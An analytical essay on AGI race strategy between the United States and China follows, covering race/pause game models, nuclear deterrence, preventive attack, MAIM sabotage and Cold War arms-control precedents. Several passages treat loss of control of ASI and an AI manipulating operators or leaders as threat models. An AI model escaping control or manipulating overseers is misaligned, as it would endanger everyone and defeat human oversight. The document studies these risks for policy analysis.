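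*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the strategic choices of the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the fastest growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Repeating the game strengthens the incentive to compete, as does the prospect of AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

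### A price for losing control

Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be much worse than defeat, and calculate how much worse it must be before a state prefers to pause. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research progress and economic size. It is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, is what a state loses if its rival builds safe ASI first. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W.
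- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, falls on both states and is measured against the value of winning safely. A catastrophe is worth −C.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is described as doubt about whether ASI is possible. In the equations one state always wins in the end, so σ actually measures how often the weaker one does.

Each state either races or pauses. If the winner paused, its ASI is safe. If it raced, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its ASI. This figure is based on surveys in which the median forecast for the chance of human extinction is often around 5 per cent, while 38 to 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of some catastrophic outcome. None of those figures compares racing with pausing, so the 15 per cent is a judgement.

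The appendix contains the equations needed to work out a threshold. Take two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5, which raises its chance from 50 to 82 per cent. Its expected payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds 1.59. A state will therefore join its rival in pausing if, compared with defeat, it considers a loss of control more than 1.59 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival is already racing, pausing makes defeat likely and only partly reduces the danger, so the state will pause only if C exceeds 8.86.

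Depending on these thresholds, the two states find themselves in one of four situations. In Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. Trust is a trust dilemma, so a mutual pause is stable as well. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is stable. Applying the appendix's equations to several gaps, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, gives these ranges of C:

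| Capability gap | Leader's chance if both act alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |
| 0.3 | 95% | none | none | below 3.93 | above 3.93 |

More uncertainty makes restraint easier, because racing does less to improve a state's odds. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds at parity to 0.76 and 2.16. A smaller prize also makes restraint easier, and setting W to 0.5 lowers the thresholds to 0.29 and 3.93. Anything that made losing less bad, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of ASI, would therefore widen the range in which a pause is stable.

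### Rivals of nearly equal strength

Roussel and colleagues conclude that Preemption dominates near parity, where a little corner-cutting on safety can decide the race. This complicates the hope that a strategic balance will make agreement easier, because two equal states may deter each other from attacking and still have more to gain from cutting corners than unequal states do.

In the table, Preemption, where racing is the only stable outcome, covers the widest range of C when one state has a modest lead. It extends furthest, up to a C of 3.1, at a gap of about 0.13, where the leader would win about 79 per cent of the time. Exact parity maximizes the range in which a mutual race is one of the stable outcomes, up to a C of 8.86. Equal states could often pause within that range, but only if they trusted each other.

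Whether balance helps or hinders therefore depends on how much the two states fear a catastrophe. If C is 5, equal states might race or pause, but a lead of 0.2 makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome. If C is 2.5, equal states can still agree to pause, but with a lead of 0.1 both race, and with a lead of 0.2 only the laggard races.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also find mixed results. In their model, states decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait and learn more about it. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the shared risk is lower than it would be in a close race. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls when the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level have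 less reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up.

### How far the assumptions carry the results

These conclusions all depend on payoffs that the modellers chose, including the payoff from a pause. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states that pause are still competing, and one of them eventually builds safe ASI and takes the prize. If a moratorium instead meant that neither built it, a state that wanted only security might value the status quo at, say, 0.9. If it broke the agreement, it would face no competitor but could still expect at most 0.85, so it would keep the agreement even if C were zero.

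How a state values defeat matters just as much. A state that considers domination by its rival as bad as extinction has a C of zero when W is 1, and it races at parity under the original rules. Katzke and Futerman attribute this attitude to states, yet they predict a trust dilemma, because they count war and the collapse of democracy among the dangers of racing and because, in their argument, mutual restraint leaves both states independent. Both papers conclude that restraint can serve a state's interests, but for different reasons, so a government might accept one argument and reject the other.

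Suppose researchers reduced the risk that a race ends in catastrophe from the assumed 15 per cent to 5 per cent without slowing the racers. At parity, the C needed for a stable mutual pause would rise from 1.59 to 6.77. Two states with a C of 3 that had been pausing would start to race, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 5 per cent. Stafford and his co-authors call this effect risk compensation. In their model, safety improvements may increase the total danger until the technology is safe enough, after which further improvements always reduce it.

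The models also treat each state as a single actor. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices, although a company may want to accelerate to earn revenue when its government would prefer to wait. Roussel and colleagues mention American elections, which reward decisions that produce results within four years. The United States and China may also have different goals. Abraham and colleagues say there is evidence that the United States concentrates more on developing the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading them through its economy.

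Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger and from what other governments perceive. Suppose two equal states estimate C differently, the first at 5 and the second at 1. The second races whatever its rival does, since 1 is below 1.59. The first would have joined a mutual pause, but with its rival racing, it races too, because 5 is below 8.86.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. These are signs of concern, but signing a declaration or opening an institute is a small sacrifice for a government compared with giving up a lead in AI. We cannot tell from them whether any government's C is above 1.59.

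## Strategic analysis of deterrence, decisive advantage and preventive attack

In the models of a catastrophic race, the modeller chooses how much a state loses when its rival wins. For the United States and China, that loss depends largely on nuclear weapons. If the winner's AI could not disable the loser's nuclear forces, the loser would be poorer and less influential than its rival but still very hard to conquer. If it could, the loser might also lose its independence.

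### Forces that survive a first strike

Nuclear deterrence works between two states when each could still retaliate after the other's best attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. It requires weapons that an enemy cannot destroy all at once, such as missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, and a command system that can still pass on orders after an attack. A state that trusts these forces does not fear losing its ability to retaliate if it waits in a crisis, so it has little reason to strike first.

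James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that second-strike forces changed what power means. A country's ability to resist invasion used to depend on the size of its army and ultimately of its economy. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even without a great-power ally. The stronger side usually won past conflicts between major powers. Fearon compares such conflicts today to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can hold out if it cares more about what is at stake.

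A reliable second strike is a serious problem for the claim that fear for the balance of power drives reinvestment. In the compounding example, state A pulled far ahead of state B by reinvesting more. If B can retaliate after any attack, A's extra wealth gives it little power over B's vital interests, though A might still gain influence and markets, or seize marginal territory. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses, however, that AI would favour defenders overall, because advancing troops have to expose themselves. But the fear of outright defeat makes sense only if AI could make a second strike unreliable.

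### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

AI might combine data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding. Fearon replies that an attacker would also have to destroy all of them at nearly the same time, along with bombers and hidden stocks of weapons. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a superintelligent system would have no test data for estimating the chance of success, and a leader would need to be nearly certain of it.

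The defender can also use decoys to make the search harder. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data in the face of deliberate deception may be computationally intractable, no matter how good the computer is. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where their rivals' anti-submarine forces could not reach them. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim.

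Better missile defence could also undermine deterrence, because a state that could stop nearly all incoming missiles would no longer fear retaliation. Fearon thinks the physical and engineering obstacles to a perfect defence are even greater than those to a disarming strike. An opponent can add decoys, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or find other means of delivery. Worries about American missile defence already appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Such countermeasures preserve deterrence, but each side ends up building new weapons to cancel the other's progress. Fearon accepts that AI could lead to more nuclear arms racing and to riskier ways of deploying and controlling the weapons.

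A cyberattack on command systems might stop a state from ordering retaliation. Fearon argues that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government while it lasted. States can isolate critical systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and protect the remaining communications with codes agreed in advance. He offers no defense against an AI that could manipulate the system's operators or a country's leaders, but he considers near-universal mind control fanciful.

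Intrusions could cause a war even if they disarmed nobody. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that does not know its systems have been compromised might enter a confrontation overestimating its strength. Fearon sees a possible benefit in uncertainty about intrusions, because commanders who suspect one will have less confidence in any complex operation. Which effect prevails would depend on whether commanders suspect the intrusion in time.

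Even without a disarming strike, automated warfare would be dangerous because it would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also worry that some governments might let AI decide whether to launch. Several states have given assurances about human control, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automation, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive. AI could make such decisions more rational, but it could also overlook things that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

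Fearon's argument is strongest against a planned attack by a cautious government. He considers such an attack unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will fire first. A modest improvement in first-strike capability could worsen that fear before the defender had time to adapt.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can set limits on what ASI might do, and compare the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. A threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon answers this kind of objection by arguing that if AI could acquire any power that physics permits, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. Both sides of this argument therefore give a state reasons not to race to ASI,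 whether or not ASI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

### The dispute over decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage does not have to begin with a disarming strike. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the same volume, lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI: offensive power that other states cannot defend against, invulnerability to attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's political system.

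Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, for the view that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. The argument relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then make further improvements faster. The systems could also copy themselves, so the leader would gain a larger workforce as well as a more capable one. A small lead could then grow before a rival had time to respond.

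On this basis, Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, because a comfortable lead would allow it to "cash in" some of its advantage by spending extra time on safety. Washington could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might become permanent.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues, argued the opposite in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argued that espionage could make any lead short-lived. They also expected better algorithms to eventually make ASI possible on widely available hardware, which would make a monopoly hard to keep. Fearon adds that somebody still has to turn a brilliant design into factories, weapons and trained units. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND volume, expect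 the major powers to reach each milestone so close together that neither will have time to reshape the international order.

The disagreement is largely about how long a lead would last compared with the time needed to use it. A state that is six months ahead gains little if new forces take three years to build. If an intelligence explosion packed five years of progress into those six months, the gap would be much wider. Theft might not close it quickly, because the rival would also need the computing power to run what it stole. But the leader would still have to wait for its factories to build new forces, unless its advantage came from something that needed little new hardware.

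Rendall and colleagues find several unsupported assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. For the plan to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then either give in to intimidation or lose a war without inflicting more harm than Washington could accept. The American government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, though the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether ASI would have the goals its makers intended. Even if AI did offer a decisive advantage, a race would not necessarily be the safe way to get it.

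### Why belief is enough to cause an attack

A government might attack its rival's AI programme because it wrongly believes the programme will succeed. Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is than on what leaders believe about it. He uses "preventive attack" to mean weakening an adversary before an anticipated conflict, through force or related means such as cyberattack. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state that thinks its deterrent will soon be useless may feel it must strike first.

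The reasoning is easier to see with a simple calculation. Suppose a state considers domination by its rival exactly as bad as nuclear war, and ignores all other costs. It believes there is a probability p that the rival's project will bring a decisive advantage. It thinks an attack has a probability q of stopping the project and a probability r of causing nuclear war. The attack reduces the risk of domination by p × q and adds a risk of war of r, so the state will favour it if

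p × q > r

With p at 30 per cent and q at 50 per cent, the state would accept up to a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war. A more sceptical government with p at 2 per cent would accept only a 1 per cent risk. If a state considered nuclear war five times as bad as domination, these limits would fall to 3 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The calculation depends only on the state's beliefs, not on the true chance of a decisive advantage.

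In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' beliefs about the first-mover advantage from AGI also affected how seriously they considered policies that could help American AI but undermine strategic stability. They wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. Mueller notes that a state in the lead might also use force to preserve its position.

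There are still good reasons to expect restraint. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while nobody has seen it, and may find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race could also worsen existing disputes, especially over Taiwan and its chip industry.

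China may not want to attack even if it takes AGI seriously. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies build AGI first, copy their work through espionage and then apply it better. An attack would cut off the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller advises a government that leads the race not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, but admits that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it to attract investment. Their claims could raise p in Beijing even if the American government made no such claims.

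### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), proposed to turn the danger of preventive attack into a source of stability. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its main threat, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), is that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for unilateral dominance through AI.

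Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power threatens to sabotage its rivals' AI projects and faces the same threat from them. The threat applies to projects that rivals consider an imminent danger to their survival, not to ordinary commercial AI. Sabotage could range from covert interference to physical damage to data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a bid for superintelligence endangers other states because the builder may dominate them if it keeps control, and they may also suffer the consequences if it loses control. They expect stability because a state that foresees sabotage has little reason to begin a project it cannot finish. According to a defence of MAIM published in AI Frontiers, stabilizing measures could turn the existing impulse towards sabotage into a framework for deterrence.

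The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A state carries out a nuclear threat after an attack that everyone can see, but it would have to carry out a MAIM threat to sabotage a rival's AI project beforehand, based on its judgement of what the rival was about to achieve. If it waited for better evidence, sabotage might no longer work. The punishment is also much milder, because the rival would lose its project instead of its cities. Mueller observes that a high chance of failure deters an attempt only if the attempt is expensive, and much of the spending on an AI project would go to chips and research that earn money anyway.

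Detection is therefore a basic problem. Mueller expects outsiders to have difficulty monitoring progress towards AGI precisely. The threat would be useless if the alarm came too late, and a false alarm could start a conflict over a commercial model. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to doubts about whether governments would watch closely enough. It argues that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, that military cyber commands prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low, and that Chinese analysts are probably as aware of AI's strategic importance as American ones. These are reasonable grounds for expecting states to look, but weaker grounds for expecting them to interpret what they find correctly, since a spy can steal a test result without knowing whether it signals an intelligence explosion.

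If a government draws a red line by saying exactly what would provoke sabotage, its threat may become more credible, but a rival can then go right up to the line. Mueller makes this point about retaliatory threats in general, and notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out explicit ones. A vague line might keep the rival further away but increase the risk of misunderstanding. For AI, the states would first have to agree on what a bid for dominance looks like.

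Sabotage could also lead to escalation. A small covert operation might avoid retaliation because the victim could not prove who was responsible, but Mueller expects that operations subtle enough to deny would usually do limited damage. A large attack would be harder to hide and might start a major war. Defenders of MAIM reply that the pursuit of ASI gives states reasons for conflict even without their proposal. Rehman and colleagues called MAIM's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but AI Frontiers answers that a bid for ASI dominance can count as an act of war, so threatening to stop it is self-defence. A rival that believed it was building AI for its economy or its own safety would presumably reject that claim and might retaliate.

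The final objection is that computing power may be too dispersed for sabotage to work. Mueller says the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Keeping the industry vulnerable in order to reassure rivals would be difficult because private companies own most of it. Better algorithms would make sabotage even harder if they allowed advanced AI to run on smaller installations. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that protecting the largest data centres by burying them would be slow and costly. This is plausible while the leading systems need enormous facilities, so MAIM may work better in the near future than later.

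In the calculation above, dispersal lowers q, the chance of stopping a project. If q falls from 50 to 10 per cent, a state with p at 30 per cent will risk sabotage only if the chance of nuclear war is below 3 per cent. The threat then loses credibility even though the state fears its rival's project as much as before. A state might also act earlier, while q is still high, which is the opposite of what MAIM is supposed to encourage. In Root's single-round model, both states choose sabotage, which MAIM is meant to hold in reserve.

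### Riding out the transition, or hurrying through it

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, start from a different lesson of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry able to withstand attack and to develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces evolve, rather than try to win the race or limit its speed. If the country can survive a rival's advances, its leaders will be under less pressure to attack and will have more choices later.

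Rideout conflicts with MAIM because it makes data centres harder to disable, and MAIM works only if rivals can disable each other's projects. Mueller identified this conflict in his earlier chapter, where he wrote that a state cannot maximize both protection, which deters attack, and vulnerability, which reassures its rival. He thinks most measures to protect an AI industry add little to offensive power, so they should cause less alarm than new weapons. But they might still alarm a government that was counting on sabotage as its last defence against another country's ASI.

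Resilience requires spare capacity and tighter security in advance, and companies may resist spending money on either. Rideout also does not remove the danger that someone loses control of an advanced system. However, it makes sense under a wide range of forecasts, because a country with reliable forces and a robust AI industry is better placed whether AGI arrives in two years or in thirty, and whether or not it proves decisive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience over threats of preventive war, but combines it with mutual restraint and assurance. That requires the rival's cooperation, whereas the United States could begin Rideout alone.

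Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND volume, would instead shorten the period before AGI. She thinks the risk is greatest then, while states are unsure what their rivals can do and what they will tolerate. She compares it to the years 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development could end this period sooner, provided governments could observe one another's progress through published tests and other signs of capability. AGI might then help them predict how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade, especially if they agreed on common methods for simulating crises.

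This argument depends heavily on transparency, because speed alone would not tell governments what their rivals were doing. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She proposes small, verifiable steps, on the assumption that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make states more secretive, in which case faster development would shift power more quickly without providing the clarity Kreps wants. In Powell's bargaining model, a gradual shift in power leaves more room for a peaceful settlement, which also counts against faster development.

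In the same book, Fearon casts further doubt on her hopes for prediction by arguing that nobody can properly test forecasts of one-off events such as a nuclear crisis, so leaders may not be able to tell a better forecast from a misleading one. Two governments that used the same simulation might share its mistakes, but they might still be safer than two governments with different mistakes if the shared model helped each anticipate the other's reaction.

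### Three dangers, and disagreement about them

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the competition might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but losing control of the AI would give even the winner a reason to regret having raced.

Besides rewarding haste, a race makes it harder for China and the United States to do safety research together. Rendall and colleagues also describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone, because a government that thought a system was safe could build it even if most others correctly judged it unsafe. They quote the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival, as some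 people during the Cold War said they would rather be dead than communist.

Rivals may disagree about how likely any of these dangers is. Rendall and colleagues note that if rivals also disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, both could enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning. Disagreement about AI's importance can undermine deterrence even when each side knows exactly what weapons the other has.

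Suppose A is building an advanced system and sees only a 2 per cent chance that it will bring a decisive advantage, while B sees a 30 per cent chance. Both think that an attack by B would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. A calculates that B would accept at most a 1 per cent risk of war, and concludes that B's threat to attack is a bluff. B would in fact accept a 15 per cent risk, so its threat is real. A continues to build and B attacks, though each has acted sensibly on its own beliefs.

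The reverse case is also dangerous. If A thinks the project could be decisive and B does not, A may expect an attack that B has no intention of making. A then hides its work and strengthens its defences, and the secrecy makes B wonder what A knows.

An agreement faces similar problems. If B asks for a pause, a sceptical A may suspect that B only wants to slow A's economy, while B may take A's refusal as evidence of a bid for dominance. In principle, their different views should make a bargain easier, because A places little value on what B most wants it to give up, and B could pay A to hold back. But a generous offer would suggest to A that the technology was worth more than it had thought, so B might hide how worried it was. This is a version of the private-information problem in Fearon's theory of war, applied to beliefs about a technology.

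Talks between experts could narrow the gap, and Mueller recommends a Chinese-American dialogue on reducing AI risks. Whether a shared view would make the two states safer depends on what that view is. If both settled on 2 per cent in the example, B would no longer attack. If both settled on 30 per cent, A would take B's threat seriously but would also want the advantage more, unless it too had come to fear losing control. Rendall and colleagues think complacency about AI may make preventive war less likely, but it may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes their control.

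## What earlier arms control shows

Rivals who distrusted each other have agreed to limit their weapons before, but rarely. World military spending was $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of world output. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that most arming is not limited by any agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this as puzzling as Fearon found war, because in each case a bargain could save both sides the cost.

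Five cases from the twentieth century each test, as far as history allows, one condition that might make agreement possible.

| Case | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Rivals can count the weapon from outside | Held for battleships until the mid-1930s, while navies competed in cruisers |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The leader offers to give up its lead in stages | No agreement |
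| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | The rivals are roughly equal | Agreement on launchers and missile defence, while warheads multiplied |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A ban has no inspection | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States receive civilian technology in return for restraint | Most states complied, while the nuclear powers went on arming |

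### Why inspection can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for failed arms control, is only part of the reason it fails. A state that wants to prove its good faith can let the other side inspect, but inspectors may learn more than whether the state is complying. For example, an inspection that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also show the inspecting state how to attack the base.

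A simplified version of their model shows how inspections can rule out any deal. States A and B divide something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. A wants to inspect B to check that B is not arming. B could get 50 by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the inspections give A a 55 per cent chance of winning a war, A can expect 44 from attacking. Since 44 and 50 add up to less than 100, some division satisfies both states. If the inspections raise A's chance to 65 per cent, A can expect 52, and no division of 100 gives A 52 and B 50. A deal is possible only if inspectors can catch cheating without raising A's chance above 62.5 per cent.

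If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make inspections thorough enough that cheating was no longer worthwhile. States need no inspectors if they can learn enough from spies and satellites, which is easiest with weapons that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. Where inspectors are needed, the danger depends on what else they might find. Inspecting a civilian factory in a country with a free press risks exposing fewer secrets than inspecting a military plant in a closed one.

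By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents plot against him. Captured recordings of his meetings support the view that he obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the war of 2003.

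### Battleships in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 to 3 to 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five powers agreed to build almost none for ten years.

The naval treaty had no inspectors and did not need them, because cheating would have been easy to see. Coe and Vaynman quote British, American and French officials who all thought a battleship was too big to hide. A battleship also took years to build, so the other powers would have had time to respond. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to verify, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them because its stocks of war material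 had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French had seen how low the stocks were, they would have doubted Britain's promise to defend them.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed by building many of about that size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the number of these cruisers for the three largest navies. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman still count more than a decade of lower spending on large warships as a success.

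Japan agreed to keep a permanently smaller navy than its rivals. Its navy was taking roughly a third of the national budget in 1921, and the United States could outbuild it. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers read its telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. A Japanese fleet of 60 per cent was strong enough near home against an enemy that had to cross an ocean, so the unequal ratio gave Japan something close to a strategic balance in its own region.

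### The bomb in 1946

The United States offered to give up the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and advisers in early 1946, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It also proposed spreading the plants among countries so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June that added penalties for violators and barred the great powers from vetoing them.

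The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed without knowing what was happening in Soviet laboratories. Each side was asking the other to trust a promise about the future, which is Fearon's commitment problem. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

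Other causes contributed. In work reviewed by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, while Zaidi and Dafoe add secrecy, concern for sovereignty and political manoeuvring in Washington. Stalin may have meant to build a bomb whatever the terms. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off was also severe, because inspectors looking for uranium and hidden plants would have mapped the closed Soviet Union for its main enemy. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, the CIA saw risks on both sides. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research and the United States to gain more from a general view of Soviet society.

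### Launchers in 1972

By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States. The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors per site, and they later cut this to one site. Neither country could then hope to stop a retaliatory strike, so neither needed extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

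The SALT I interim agreement froze missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. On submarines, the United States could have up to 710 and the Soviet Union up to 950. The United States accepted the lower numbers because it led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, neither of which the agreement limited.

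Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a similar freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. That proposal required inspections, which Moscow rejected and American officials privately did not want either. Coe and Vaynman credit SALT I's success to satellites, which could count silos and submarines from orbit. Two things weaken this explanation. The United States had been recovering film from spy satellites since 1960, so by SALT I the satellites were better but not new. And, as they mention in a footnote, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. Because better surveillance and near parity arrived together, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed to the agreement.

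The agreement also didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, partly because satellite images could show a silo but not how many warheads the missile inside it carried. Both countries went on to add thousands of warheads without adding launchers, much as navies turned to building cruisers after the 1922 treaty limited battleships.

Cold War arms control had motives besides fear for the strategic balance. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together in the ABM Treaty. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the search for stability only partly explains the Cold War talks, because the superpowers also used them to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces the first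 impetus for nuclear arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax escaped from one of its plants in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow blamed tainted meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

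This case does not fit Coe and Vaynman's theory well. Laboratories are small and look civilian, so outsiders cannot monitor them well, and inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets. The theory would therefore predict no agreement. The United States may have signed partly because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the treaty required it to give up little. The trade-off between monitoring and secrecy reappeared when other states tried to add inspections. According to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 primarily to protect its biodefence work, even though it knew by then how much the Soviets had hidden.

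### Civilian technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other parties renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

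President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread, but so did American alliances, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a weapon in 2006.

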